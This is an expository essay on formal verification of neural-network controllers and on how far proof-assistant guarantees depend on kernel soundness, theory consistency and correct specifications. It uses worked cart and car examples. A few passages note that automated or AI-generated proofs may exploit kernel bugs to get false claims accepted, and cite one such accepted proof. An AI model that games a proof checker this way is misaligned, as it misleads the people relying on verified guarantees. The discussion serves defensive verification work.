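# How far formally verified safety guarantees depend on the consistency of proof-assistant foundations

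## What a machine-checked guarantee about a learned controller consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine behaves as its designers intend. A proof covers all inputs, whereas testing tries only some. Engineers first applied formal verification to hardware and conventional software, and more recently to learned controllers, which are control programs whose behaviour comes from training. These are usually neural networks that map measurements to actions. A guarantee about such a controller consists of a formal statement of what it does and a proof of that statement accepted by a proof-checking program. The proof is a chain of steps in a logical theory. If the theory contains a contradiction, or the checking program has a fault, a false statement can be accepted, so acceptance alone does not establish that a statement is true. This is one of several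 dangers, and judging its size requires examining the whole argument.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the field's oldest benchmark, the aircraft controller ACAS Xu, as an example. A network receives five measurements that relate the aircraft to an intruder (distance, angles, relative speeds) and outputs one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote down nine properties the network should have. One is that it must not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

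A formal specification is a requirement written in a language exact enough for a program to process. Most specifications of a network f have the form "for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds", where P is a condition on the network's inputs and Q is a condition on its outputs. A network verifier is a program that decides such claims. It either finds an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or concludes that no such input exists.

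Such a claim covers a single use of the network, but passengers' safety depends on thousands of uses in a row, with wind and inertia acting in between. One way to extend the claim to the whole sequence is to write the rest of the argument in a proof assistant.

### Theories, kernels and consistency

A theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference. It proves a statement if a finite chain of rule applications leads from the axioms to that statement. A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write such proofs and which checks each step mechanically. Lean, Rocq, Agda and Isabelle are examples, and they do not all use the same theory. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026), which uses Lean to verify part of a blockchain system, puts the logical strength of Lean's theory slightly above that of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation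 of mathematics.

Proof assistants are large programs, but most of their code can be wrong without harm because one part, the kernel, decides whether to accept a proof. Avigad and colleagues explain that if faulty automation builds an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. Kernel soundness means that the kernel accepts only what its theory proves.

Designers have built kernels in two ways. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes one that goes back to Robin Milner's work in the 1970s and survives in Isabelle. The programming language lets a program create an object of type "theorem" only by calling the inference rules, so nobody needs to store the proof. Lean stores the proof as an object that the kernel or any other checker can check again. Paulson considers stored proofs a needless burden. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*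 that one of their main advantages is that they allow the untrusted code that builds a proof to be separate from the kernel that checks it.

Avigad and colleagues use "trusted computing base" as another name for the kernel. For a guarantee about a controller, it is more useful to include everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, from the axioms down to the hardware. In September 2026, for example, Lean 4.33.1 displayed its blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The fault was in a low-level function that extracts parts of strings, so anyone who trusted the check marks was also trusting that function. Trail of Bits stress that the fault is not a kernel soundness issue.

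A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, that is, if there is no statement A for which it proves both A and not-A. It may seem that a single contradiction in some remote corner of a theory would spoil only that corner. In ordinary logic it spoils everything. Suppose the theory proves A and also proves not-A, and let B be any statement at all:

- A holds; therefore "A or B" holds, since one half is enough.
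- But not-A holds too, which rules out the first half.
- Therefore B holds.

The derivation works for any statement B, so an inconsistent theory proves both "the aircraft never collides" and "the aircraft always collides". Type theories such as Lean's express this through a proposition, False, which should have no proof, and a rule that derives any statement from a proof of False. This is why someone who finds a soundness flaw in a proof assistant usually demonstrates it with a short proof of False.

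### A cart on a track

A small example makes it possible to see where a contradiction would enter a safety argument, and where it would not. A cart runs on a straight track. Its position x is its distance from the middle, in metres, and the track ends at x = 1 and x = −1. Once per time step a neural network N reads the position and moves the cart by N(x), while a disturbance w (draught, uneven floor) moves it a little further. The next position is

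x' = x + N(x) + w, with |w| ≤ 0.2.

Training has produced a network that roughly halves the distance to the middle, so N(x) is near −0.5x, though nobody has a formula for it that a person could read. A network verifier examines the trained network and reports:

|N(x) + 0.5x| ≤ 0.2 whenever |x| ≤ 1.

The rest is school algebra. The next position is x' = 0.5x + (N(x) + 0.5x) + w. If |x| ≤ 1, the three terms are at most 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 in absolute value, so |x'| ≤ 0.9. A cart that is on the track at one step is therefore on the track at the next, with at least 0.1 to spare, and by induction a cart that starts with |x| ≤ 1 never leaves that range. The induction is needed because the verifier's report covers only |x| ≤ 1, and the network might do anything at x = 1.3. The argument holds because each step keeps the cart in the region where the report applies.

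The formal theorem states that for every starting position x₀ with |x₀| ≤ 1, every sequence of disturbances of size at most 0.2, and every number of steps n, the position xₙ satisfies |xₙ| ≤ 1. The proof assistant checks the algebra and the induction. The bound on N is an imported result, which the proof assistant accepts from an outside program without deriving it.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) contains a published example similar to the cart. It proves in Agda that a car controlled by a neural network stays on a road 6 metres wide when the crosswind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and a sensor misreads the car's position by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y and outputs a change c(x, y) in sideways velocity. The only fact the proof needs about the network is that |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever both readings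 lie within 3.25 of the centre line.

That expression follows from the car's motion. The next position equals twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus the network's output, plus the shift in the wind. The network receives sensor readings rather than positions, and replacing readings with positions in the expression adds an error of up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The total stays below 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, which is half the width of the road. Agda checks this by induction over the list of wind shifts and sensor errors, as with the cart.

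Daggitt and colleagues split every proof of this kind into three lemmas. One shows that the system is safe with any controller that has a certain property, here the bound of 1.25. Another translates that property from metres into the rescaled numbers that the network actually receives; for the car, readings between −3.25 and 3.25 become inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. The remaining lemma says that this particular network meets the translated requirement, and a network verifier named Marabou settles it. (The cart's network takes metres directly, so its proof needs no translation.)

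The reason for using an outside program is scale. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest networks that anyone had verified wholly inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, whereas specialised verifiers could handle up to millions. In *Vehicle*, an earlier account of the same car, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) used a network of over 20,000 nodes, which they admit was complete overkill for the task, and Marabou needed about 20 seconds on a laptop to verify it. The Agda file declares the network only as a postulate, which is a name with a type and no definition. To check that the recorded verdict still stands, a short command makes the Vehicle tool compare a hash of the network file with the one it stored, so retraining the network invalidates the proof.

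### From an accepted proof to a cart in bounds

Even if the kernel has accepted the cart theorem, one needs six further premises to conclude that the cart in the laboratory stays on its track.

1. The theory is consistent.
2. The kernel accepts only what the theory proves.
3. The imported bound on the network is true.
4. The formal statement says what its authors meant.
5. The deployed network and its arithmetic match the verified ones.
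6. The model of the cart and the disturbance is right.

If the kernel is sound (premise 2), a statement it accepts is provable from its assumptions, which include the imported bound. Consistency and the truth of that bound (premises 1 and 3) are meant to ensure that the provable statement is also true. However, consistency rules out contradictions and not every falsehood, so how far it supports the statement's truth depends on the statement's form. The result so far is a true statement about symbols. Premise 4 makes it a statement about an ideal cart with an ideal network, premise 5 replaces the ideal network with the real one, and premise 6 replaces the ideal cart with the real one.

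Only premises 1 and 2 concern foundations. A machine-checked proof in pure mathematics also depends on premise 4. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists what must still be assumed after the strictest check it describes, in which a tool rebuilds the proof in isolation and passes it to several checkers: Lean's logic is sound, no bug affects all the checkers at once, the tool and its isolation work correctly, and the theorem statement contains no human error. These assumptions correspond to premises 1, 2 and 4. Premises 3, 5 and 6 are needed because the theorem here is about a machine with a trained part.

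How much the guarantee relies on premise 2 depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible because a program that searches for anything the kernel will accept could find a bug that no person would hit by accident in ten years.

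Lean's developers have recently addressed premises 1 and 2 together. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now includes an additional kernel, con-leche, and that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote both the program and its consistency proof under heavy human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This leaves fewer assumptions: that set theory is consistent, that Lean's official kernel was right to accept this proof, and that the compiler and runtime carry out con-leche's code as written. For the cart, this would considerably strengthen the support for premises 1 and 2 but leave the other four premises unchanged.

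In the car example, premise 3, the truth of the imported bound, rests on trust. Daggitt and colleagues write that the proof assistant "must trust" Vehicle's assertion about the network; they hope to replace the assertion with a certificate, data that a simpler program can use to confirm the answer. The effect of a false bound on the proof depends on how the network appears in it. Suppose the verifier has erred, and the cart's network actually outputs 0.3 at x = 0.8, which sends the cart to 1.1 even in still air. If N is a postulate, the theory remains consistent, because some function, such as −0.5x, satisfies the reported bound. The theorem is then correct about that function but useless for the cart. If N is instead defined by an explicit formula with all its weights, N(0.8) = 0.3 is provable in the theory. This contradicts the imported bound, so every statement becomes provable. The verifier's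 error therefore breaks only premise 3 in the first formalisation, but premise 1 as well in the second.

Avigad and colleagues illustrate premise 4 with a library whose definition of multiplication is wrong. In that library, a flawless proof that mul x y = mul y x does not establish that multiplication is commutative. They add that users gain confidence in a definition by proving that it has the expected properties. For the cart, the statement depends on what "position" means and where zero is.

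Premise 5 often fails in a small way, because verifiers mostly reason about real numbers while deployed networks compute with rounded ones. Daggitt and colleagues concede that using exact fractions in place of floating-point numbers compromises soundness. The order of operations also matters, because with rounding a + (b + c) can differ from (a + b) + c, and parallel hardware does not always add in the same order. Cordeiro and colleagues state that certificates from real-valued verifiers do not hold for floating-point implementations. They cite an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for floating-point counterexamples to such certificates, and networks by Zombori and colleagues with backdoors that verifiers miss if they ignore rounding.

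How much rounding matters depends on the slack in the proof. If rounding changes the output of the cart's network by at most e, the bound on the next position becomes 0.9 + e, so the proof still holds for any e up to 0.1, which is far larger than ordinary rounding error. The car's proof uses up its whole 3 metres, so any protection against rounding must come from the distance that the network happens to keep from the limit of 1.25. A designer can make the guarantee more robust by proving a little more than the theorem needs. Slack does not help if somebody deploys a different network. Vehicle's hash ties the proof to a file on disk, but checking that the deployed file is the same one is a separate task.

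The guarantee also depends on the model of the physical system. The cart's theorem assumes that |w| ≤ 0.2, and a single gust of 0.35 at the end of the track could put the cart at 1.05. The theorem covers positions only at the time steps, so it does not rule out the cart running past the end and back between them. Daggitt and colleagues say that their car is a toy scenario and that real dynamics are far more complicated. Better kernels or theories cannot show that the model is accurate, because that requires physical measurements, such as how level the floor is.

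### Inconsistent theory, unsound kernel, wrong specification

"The proof was wrong" can refer to at least three different events, and a bad controller shows how they differ. If the cart's network is replaced with one that pushes outward, N(x) = 0.5x, the cart moves from x = 0.8 to 1.2 and off the track, so the claim that it stays within |x| ≤ 1 is false. In each of the cases below, that claim, or one that looks very much like it, is still marked as verified.

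*The theory is inconsistent.* Suppose that, while setting up the algebra, someone adds the convenient axiom that (a/b) · b = a for all numbers a and b. This is true whenever b is not zero, but when a = 1 and b = 0, the left side is a number times zero, which is 0, and the right side is 1. The theory now proves 0 = 1 and therefore, by the derivation above, that the cart stays on its track. The kernel has made no mistake, and any other correct checker for the same theory would accept the same proof. Lean has a command that prints the axioms behind a theorem, and The Lean Language Reference warns that a theorem that uses any axiom beyond the three standard ones is valid only relative to the soundness of the added axiom. The command would list the careless axiom, but it would not reveal a contradiction among the built-in rules, which would do the same damage.

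*The kernel is unsound.* Suppose now that the axioms are consistent, but a fault in the kernel's code for comparing fractions makes it accept 1.7 ≤ 1. For the outward-pushing network, the best true bound is |N(x) + 0.5x| ≤ 1, so the sum that should be at most 1 is 0.5 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.7, and the kernel wrongly accepts the proof. The theory does not prove 1.7 ≤ 1, and a second checker without the fault would reject the proof. A real case occurred in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. de Moura traced the error to a missing check in the kernel and called it an implementation bug and "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". In terms of the cart example, premise 2 had failed but premise 1 had not.

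*The specification is wrong.* This can happen even when the theory and the kernel are faultless. Suppose the author means to require that the cart starts on the track, −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1, but types 1 ≤ x₀ ≤ −1. No number satisfies this condition, so it is trivially true that every cart that meets it stays in bounds. The proof takes one line for any network, including the outward-pushing one, and every checker will accept it.

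The slip is easy to make. In their 2022 account of the car, Daggitt and colleagues print an intermediate form of their specification with the range "3.25 <= p0 <= -3.25". This appears to be a misprint, since the Agda code in the same paper has the bounds the right way round. No value of p0 satisfies the printed range, so if a range like that had reached the verifier, it would have found no counterexample for any network, trained or not. A simple defence is to prove one more theorem in the proof assistant, stating that at least one starting position satisfies the condition. Taking x₀ = 0 proves this for the correct cart specification, but no proof exists for the mistyped one if the theory is consistent.

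## From provable to true

If a proof assistant's foundation is consistent, all the statements of one kind that it proves are true, and most safety claims are of that kind. Other statements it proves may still be false.

A universal statement, which logicians call a Π₁ statement, is a claim that every natural number passes a test that a computer can run. An example is "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes." For any one even number, a program can try every pair of smaller primes and is certain to finish with a yes or no. No program can confirm the whole claim by trying numbers, because there are infinitely many, but a single failure would refute it.

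### Why consistency is enough for universal statements

Let T be a theory that contains basic arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes it as having seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and no principle of induction. Suppose that T proves "every n passes the test P" and that this claim is false.

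1. Some particular number k fails the test, since that is what it means for the claim to be false.
2. A computer that runs the test on k stops after finitely many steps with the answer "no".
3. Each of those steps is a calculation with particular numbers, which T can reproduce from its axioms. Put together, they form a proof in T that k fails.
4. T also proves that k passes, by putting k for n in the general claim.
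5. T proves a statement and its negation, so T is inconsistent.

A consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic therefore proves only true universal statements. The argument depends most on the third step. That step works because even a very weak theory can calculate with particular numbers, which requires applying a few rules repeatedly but no general laws.

The outward-pushing network from the previous section, N(x) = 0.5x, is an example. The claim that its cart stays on the track, |x| ≤ 1, is false because from x = 0.8 the cart's next position in still air is 1.2. Any theory with basic arithmetic can prove that 8 tenths plus 4 tenths is 12 tenths, which is more than 10 tenths. If the same theory also proved that the cart stays on the track, it would be inconsistent.

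The argument goes back to David Hilbert, who in the 1920s wanted to justify the use of infinite sets in mathematics. Notes from the University of Birmingham give both the argument and its converse, which is that an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including false universal ones. So a theory with basic arithmetic is consistent exactly when every universal statement it proves is true. Hilbert hoped to prove by elementary means that the theories of abstract mathematics are consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 was an obstacle because it shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The grounds for believing a theory consistent must therefore come from outside it.

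If someone simulates a verified cart in exact arithmetic and finds that it leaves the track, then the theory is inconsistent, the kernel is unsound, or the imported bound is false. This assumes that the simulation and the theorem describe the same cart.

### "Never", "eventually" and deadlines

Safety claims mostly say that something never happens, for example that a cart never leaves its track or that an aircraft controller never outputs "clear of conflict" with an intruder dead ahead. Other requirements say that something eventually happens, such as the brakes engaging, the alarm sounding or the cart coming back towards the middle. The difference matters here because a computer can confirm that an event happens by running the system until it does, but no amount of running can show that an event which hasn't happened yet never will.

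To keep the classification simple, we assume that the cart starts in still air and that its starting position in metres and the network's outputs are all exact fractions.

| Claim | Form | What the theory needs for a proof to imply truth |
|---|---|---|
| From every start on the track, the cart never leaves \|x\| ≤ 1 | universal (Π₁) | consistency |
| From x = 0.9, the cart eventually comes within 0.5 of the middle | existential (Σ₁) | 1-consistency |
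| From every start on the track, the cart eventually comes within 0.5 of the middle | "for every … there is …" (Π₂) | 1-consistency |
| From every start on the track, the cart comes within 0.5 of the middle in at most three steps | universal (Π₁) | consistency |

A theory is 1-consistent if every existential statement of this simple kind that it proves is true. This condition is stronger than consistency, and it covers the third row as well as the second, because a proof for every start yields a proof of an existential statement for each particular start.

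Kripke (2021) points out in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* that Hilbert's school was in effect aiming at 1-consistency, although most accounts mention only consistency. Hilbert's school replaced every phrase "there is a number such that" with a term that stood for one such number, then tried to find numerals for all the terms in a proof, starting with zeros and revising the values that failed. Had the method worked as they expected, every proof that something eventually happens would have yielded a number that made the claim true.

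An engineer can often get that number by other means. The cart's imported bound implies that in still air the absolute value of the next position is at most 0.5|x| + 0.2. From a start at 1, the worst-case positions are 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, so three steps are enough. The fourth row of the table is therefore no harder to prove than the third, and it requires less of the theory. It is also more useful, because a proof that brakes eventually engage sets no limit on how long they take.

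### Real positions and strict bounds

The actual cart theorem is about real-valued positions and disturbances. There are uncountably many of these, and a program cannot receive an arbitrary real number as input. The claim still amounts to a universal statement if the network's function N is continuous and computable. Continuous means that N(x) changes little when x changes little. Computable means that a program can calculate N(x) to any requested precision, given x precisely enough.

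Suppose that some real starting position and some real disturbances put the cart beyond the end of the track after n steps, say at 1.003. The final position comes from repeatedly adding and applying N, so it depends continuously on the start and the n disturbances. Small enough changes to those numbers therefore move it by less than 0.003. Within the permitted ranges there are fractions arbitrarily close to each number, so some fractional start and fractional disturbances also send the cart past 1. A program can calculate the final position for those fractions with increasing precision, and it confirms the violation once the possible error is smaller than the overshoot.

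Every violation thus leaves a finite record consisting of the number of steps, a list of fractions and a sufficient precision. One can number all possible records 0, 1, 2, and so on. "The cart never leaves |x| ≤ 1" is then the universal statement that none of these numbers corresponds to the record of a violation. For the argument to apply to an accepted proof, the theory must also prove that the program computes N.

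If the network is only a postulate with an imported bound, there is no program to run, but the proof doesn't need one because it works for every function that obeys the bound. One can treat the deviation N(x) + 0.5x as a second disturbance d of size at most 0.2 and claim that a cart with x' = 0.5x + d + w never leaves the track. This claim is universal and doesn't mention the network. That the real network obeys the bound remains a separate premise.

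The argument relied on the overshoot being positive, which it always is when a non-strict bound is violated. For example, leaving |x| ≤ 1 means that |x| exceeds 1 by some amount, however small. But a network can violate a strict bound, such as "N(x) < 1 for all |x| ≤ 1", by outputting exactly 1, in which case the overshoot is zero.

The search for a violation can then fail in two ways. The function 1 − (x² − 0.5)² equals 1 only where x² = 0.5, and the solutions are irrational, so a search through fractions would never find the violation. And even if the function equals 1 at a fraction, a program that delivers only approximations cannot establish this. However many digits it computes, the value might still be exactly 1 or below 1 by less than the remaining error.

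The strict bound is equivalent to an existence claim. A continuous function on a closed interval attains its largest value, so if it stays below 1, it does so by some definite gap. "N(x) < 1 throughout" is therefore equivalent to "there is a k such that N(x) ≤ 1 − 2⁻ᵏ throughout", and a program can search for a k that works. The strict bound thus belongs in the second row of the table, with the claims about what eventually happens.

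Stating an explicit margin solves this problem. "N(x) ≤ 0.99 throughout" is non-strict, so it is universal, and it implies the strict bound. The algebra for the cart already includes a margin, since it gives |x'| ≤ 0.9 when |x'| ≤ 1 would be enough. The proof for the car in *Vehicle* needs a quantity to stay strictly below 1.25, so a designer could have the network verifier prove that it is at most 1.249.

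A margin helps verification algorithms for a similar reason. *Verisig* (2018) checks systems with neural network controllers whose neurons apply the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. No one has found an algorithm known to settle every exact question about what such networks can output. Relaxing all the constraints by a fixed positive fraction δ makes the problem decidable, meaning that a program can always settle it in finite time. However, the answer may be uninformative when the true value lies within δ of the boundary.

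### Networks whose bounds a program can decide

Many networks use a simpler function, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If all the weights are fractions and each input ranges between two given fractions (a region called a box), a program can decide whether the outputs satisfy any given linear bound, strict or not.

If we assume, for each neuron, that its input is positive or that it is negative, every ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to a linear formula. The inputs that satisfy these assumptions form a region defined by linear inequalities. A point in that region violates the bound exactly when it solves a finite list of linear inequalities with rational coefficients. Standard methods can determine exactly whether such a point exists, and if one does, there is one with rational coordinates.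 The program checks each combination of signs this way and then stops.

A network with two neurons makes a small example:

N(x) = 0.4 · ReLU(−x) − 0.6 · ReLU(x)

For x ≥ 0 the first term vanishes and N(x) = −0.6x. For x ≤ 0 the second term vanishes and N(x) = −0.4x. So N(x) + 0.5x is −0.1x on the right half of the track and 0.1x on the left. A linear function on an interval takes its extreme values at the endpoints, so it is enough to check x = −1, 0 and 1. The deviation is at most 0.1, which is within the 0.2 bound that the cart's proof requires.

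The signs of k neurons can have 2ᵏ combinations, so this method is impractical for large networks, and real verifiers are designed to avoid checking most of the cases. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that confirming that no violation exists is coNP-complete for a broad class of ReLU specifications. A proposed violation can be checked quickly, but no known method rules out violations quickly in every case.

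All that matters here is that the calculation is finite. A consistent theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce a finite calculation, so it cannot prove a false bound on a ReLU network over a box, even a strict one. In principle it can also prove every true bound by itself, but the proofs would be enormous, so the car's proof imports its bound from Marabou.

It is not known whether a program can decide verification questions for sigmoid networks. Alfred Tarski showed that a program can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison with "and", "not" and "for all". Whether this remains true with the exponential function added is an open problem. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that deciding verification questions for networks with sigmoid and related functions is equivalent to that problem.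 A non-strict bound on such a network is still universal, however. The step from consistency to truth requires only that a program could confirm a violation if there were one, even if no program could confirm that there is none.

Even for ReLU networks, decidability covers only a fixed number of uses of the network. Ten steps of the cart, for example, can be written out in a row as one larger ReLU network, which is still decidable. But a claim that something never happens covers every number of steps, so the cart's proof needs an induction as well as a verifier.

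### A shutdown that never comes

A hypothetical controller shows what consistency does not guarantee. While it drives the cart, it also lists all the derivations of a theory T, one by one, and shuts down if it finds one that ends in a contradiction. T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem to apply. Because T is consistent, the controller never shuts down.

Adding the axiom "T is inconsistent" to T gives a new theory U. The axiom is false, but U is consistent. If U led to a contradiction, T could refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

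U proves that the controller will shut down. Its extra axiom states that some derivation in T ends in a contradiction, and the controller goes through all the derivations in turn, so it must reach that one. A flawless kernel for U would accept this proof even though the theorem is false.

U is consistent but not 1-consistent. It proves that the controller shuts down at some step, and for each particular step it also proves that the controller has not shut down by then. This doesn't produce a contradiction, because a derivation can use only finitely many of those facts, and no finite number of them conflicts with "at some step it shuts down". If the claim had included a deadline, such as a million steps, U could have refuted it with a proof that works through the search up to that step, so U would have been inconsistent if it had also proved the claim.

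U can also prove a false strict bound. Suppose a network outputs the same number c for every input. If the first contradiction in the list of T's derivations is number m, then c = 1 − 2⁻ᵐ; if there is none, c = 1. This number is computable, because checking the first k derivations fixes c to within 2⁻ᵏ. Since T is consistent, c = 1, but U proves c < 1. U does not prove c ≤ 0.99, or c ≤ r for any other specific number r below 1, because those bounds are false universal statements.

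U is as reliable as any other consistent theory on universal claims. If it proved that the cart never leaves its track, the cart never would, even though one of U's axioms is plainly false. Nobody would choose to work in U, but the example matters because an argument for trusting a proof assistant may stop at showing that its theory is consistent, and a claim about what eventually happens needs one more step.

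### What Lean proves and what set theory proves

Comparing Lean with set theory can establish more than Lean's consistency. The comparison uses ZFC, the usual Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms with the axiom of choice, plus axioms about inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by set-theoretic operations such as forming the set of all subsets. Lean's types are arranged in an infinite series of levels called universes, and inaccessible cardinals provide sets large enough to represent them.

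By 2021, Mario Carneiro had proved that Lean's theory is equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axioms "there are at least n inaccessible cardinals", one axiom for each natural number n, as discussed in an exchange on a Lean forum (Huỳnh and Carneiro, 2021). This means that if either theory is consistent, so is the other. So anyone who believes that the set theory is consistent can rely on every universal statement that Lean proves.

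Equiconsistent theories can prove different things. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the standard example of ZFC and ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent", which are equiconsistent. These are T and U again, with ZFC as T. The second theory proves the false shutdown claim, and ZFC does not if it is 1-consistent. Equiconsistency alone therefore does not rule out Lean's theory having the same defect as U.

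Bresolin and Mamino rule this out relative to set theory. They prove that Lean and the set theory have the same theorems among the sentences of second-order arithmetic, a language for statements about all natural numbers and all sets of natural numbers. Their opening example is the twin prime conjecture, which claims that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Its logical form is that for every number there is a larger one that begins such a pair, so it belongs in the third row of the table, where consistency is not enough. By their theorem, if the conjecture has a proof in Lean, it also has one in the set theory.

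Each half of the argument builds a copy of one theory inside the other.

- *From set theory to Lean.* Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to define, inside a type theory like Lean's, a type whose elements behave like sets. If set theory proves a sentence, Lean proves that the sentence holds of these imitation sets. Bresolin and Mamino then show that the natural numbers among the imitation sets match Lean's own natural numbers one for one, with the same addition and multiplication, and that the sets of numbers match too. The sentence therefore holds of Lean's own numbers. They have formalised this step in Lean.
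- *From Lean to set theory.* Carneiro's model assigns a set to every type in Lean, and a proposition that Lean proves receives a non-empty set. Bresolin and Mamino check that the set assigned to Lean's natural numbers is an exact copy of the natural numbers of set theory. A sentence that Lean proves about its numbers is therefore provable in set theory about the ordinary ones.

Equiconsistency does not guarantee that the numbers match, because a copy of a theory can be free of contradictions and still contain the wrong numbers. Bresolin and Mamino note that Lean can also construct a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds. The "proof of a contradiction" in that model has a code number, but this number is an extra element after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it codes no real proof. Transferring theorems about numbers through such a model would import the false shutdown.

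The exact form of the set theory also matters. The abstract of *Reflections on Trusting Lean* describes it as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The proof uses the list of separate axioms in Carneiro's result, which state, for each n, that there are at least n inaccessibles. Any one proof is finite and uses only finitely many of these axioms, so a model with enough inaccessibles for that proof suffices. The single axiom "there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals" is stronger. With it, set theory could prove that the theory with the separate axioms is consistent, and hence that Lean's theory is too. Lean's consistency is a universal statement about numbers that Lean, if consistent, cannot prove, so Lean and the set theory with the single axiom would no longer have the same theorems.

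Members of the Lean community had worked out the idea informally some months before. Rute (2025) raised the question in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, posted on a Lean forum on 31 December, and within a day the replies had sketched both halves. James Hanson explained there why separate models for each n are enough. He also thought that the agreement should extend well beyond second-order arithmetic, except to statements containing Lean's choice operator, which picks an unspecified element from any non-empty type. Mirek Olšák added that Lean's libraries sometimes use that operator for dummy values, such as the "limit" of something that has no limit. A specification about where a cart comes to rest could include such a value without its author noticing.

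The cart theorem fits within second-order arithmetic, because a set of natural numbers can encode a real number or an infinite sequence of real numbers. A theorem about every controller function that obeys a bound does not fit as it stands, because the language cannot quantify over all functions from reals to reals. Treating the controller's deviation as a second disturbance, as above, avoids this problem for the cart.

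For claims that something never happens, the theorem adds little to what consistency already guarantees. It is more useful for claims that something eventually happens, but there it shows only that Lean is as reliable as the set theory, not that either is reliable. If the set theory were consistent but proved that a system eventually shuts down when it never does, Lean would prove the same falsehood. Most mathematicians who accept ZFC and the inaccessible cardinals believe not only that the axioms are consistent but also that what they imply about natural numbers is true. Anyone who believes this can now have the same confidence in what Lean proves about natural numbers.

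### Consistent and inconsistent theories compared

An accepted proof that the cart never leaves its track shows that this is true of the cart as formalised, for every starting state, every permitted disturbance and every number of steps, provided that the kernel is sound, the imported bound is true and the theory is consistent. The same conditions suffice for claims with a deadline and for bounds with a stated gap. A proof that something eventually happens, with no deadline, is conclusive only if the theory is also 1-consistent.

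If the theory is inconsistent, it proves every statement, so a proof of the claim would exist whether or not the claim was true, and the accepted proof is no evidence about the cart.

A contradiction in the axioms for very large sets removes one reason to believe the claim, but it does not make the claim false. A cart whose network stays within 0.2 of −0.5x remains on the track, because 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 is still 0.9. Settling whether the claim is true would take either a proof in a theory without the contradiction or an actual run in which the cart goes over the end.

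## Reasons to believe the theories in use are consistent

Anyone who relies on the cart's guarantee needs reasons to believe that the theory behind it is consistent. Consistency proofs exist, but each one relies on a second theory because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### What a consistency proof can achieve

The theorem applies to any theory T that meets these conditions:

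- A program can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom of T.
- T contains enough arithmetic to reason about derivations, which one encodes as numbers. Peano arithmetic, roughly Robinson arithmetic plus the principle of induction, is more than enough.
- T is consistent.

Let Con(T) be the universal statement "no number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms of T". Then T does not prove Con(T).

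1. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G for which T proves "G holds exactly when T does not prove G".
2. Suppose T proved G. The derivation would be a finite object that T can check, so T would also prove "T proves G", and from that not-G. T would be inconsistent.
3. Step 2 uses only elementary facts about derivations, so T can reproduce it. T therefore proves "if Con(T), then T does not prove G", which amounts to "if Con(T), then G".
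4. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

Whether T can prove its own consistency depends on how "derivation" is defined. Suppose a derivation counts only if no derivation with the same or a smaller code number ends in 0 = 1. If T is consistent, this condition excludes nothing. T easily proves that no derivation that counts ends in 0 = 1, because any derivation ending in 0 = 1 fails the condition. That proof works whether or not T is consistent, so it gives no reason to believe that T is consistent.

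A proof of Con(T) in T would tell us little, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof if T is consistent, and Löb's theorem extends this limit to other statements in T about what T proves. A theory whose theorems are all provable in T cannot prove Con(T) either, because T would then prove it too. A consistency proof for T must therefore use some principle that T lacks, and it is only as convincing as that principle.

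Gerhard Gentzen's classic 1936 consistency proof for Peano arithmetic combines elementary reasoning with induction along an ordering much longer than that of the natural numbers. Peano arithmetic cannot justify this induction, and someone who doubts ordinary induction has little reason to accept the longer kind.

### Ranking the foundations

Logicians call a theory T stronger than S if T proves Con(S), the statement that S is consistent. S is then safer to trust than T, because anyone who trusts T has a proof that S is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S cannot prove Con(T) if S is consistent.

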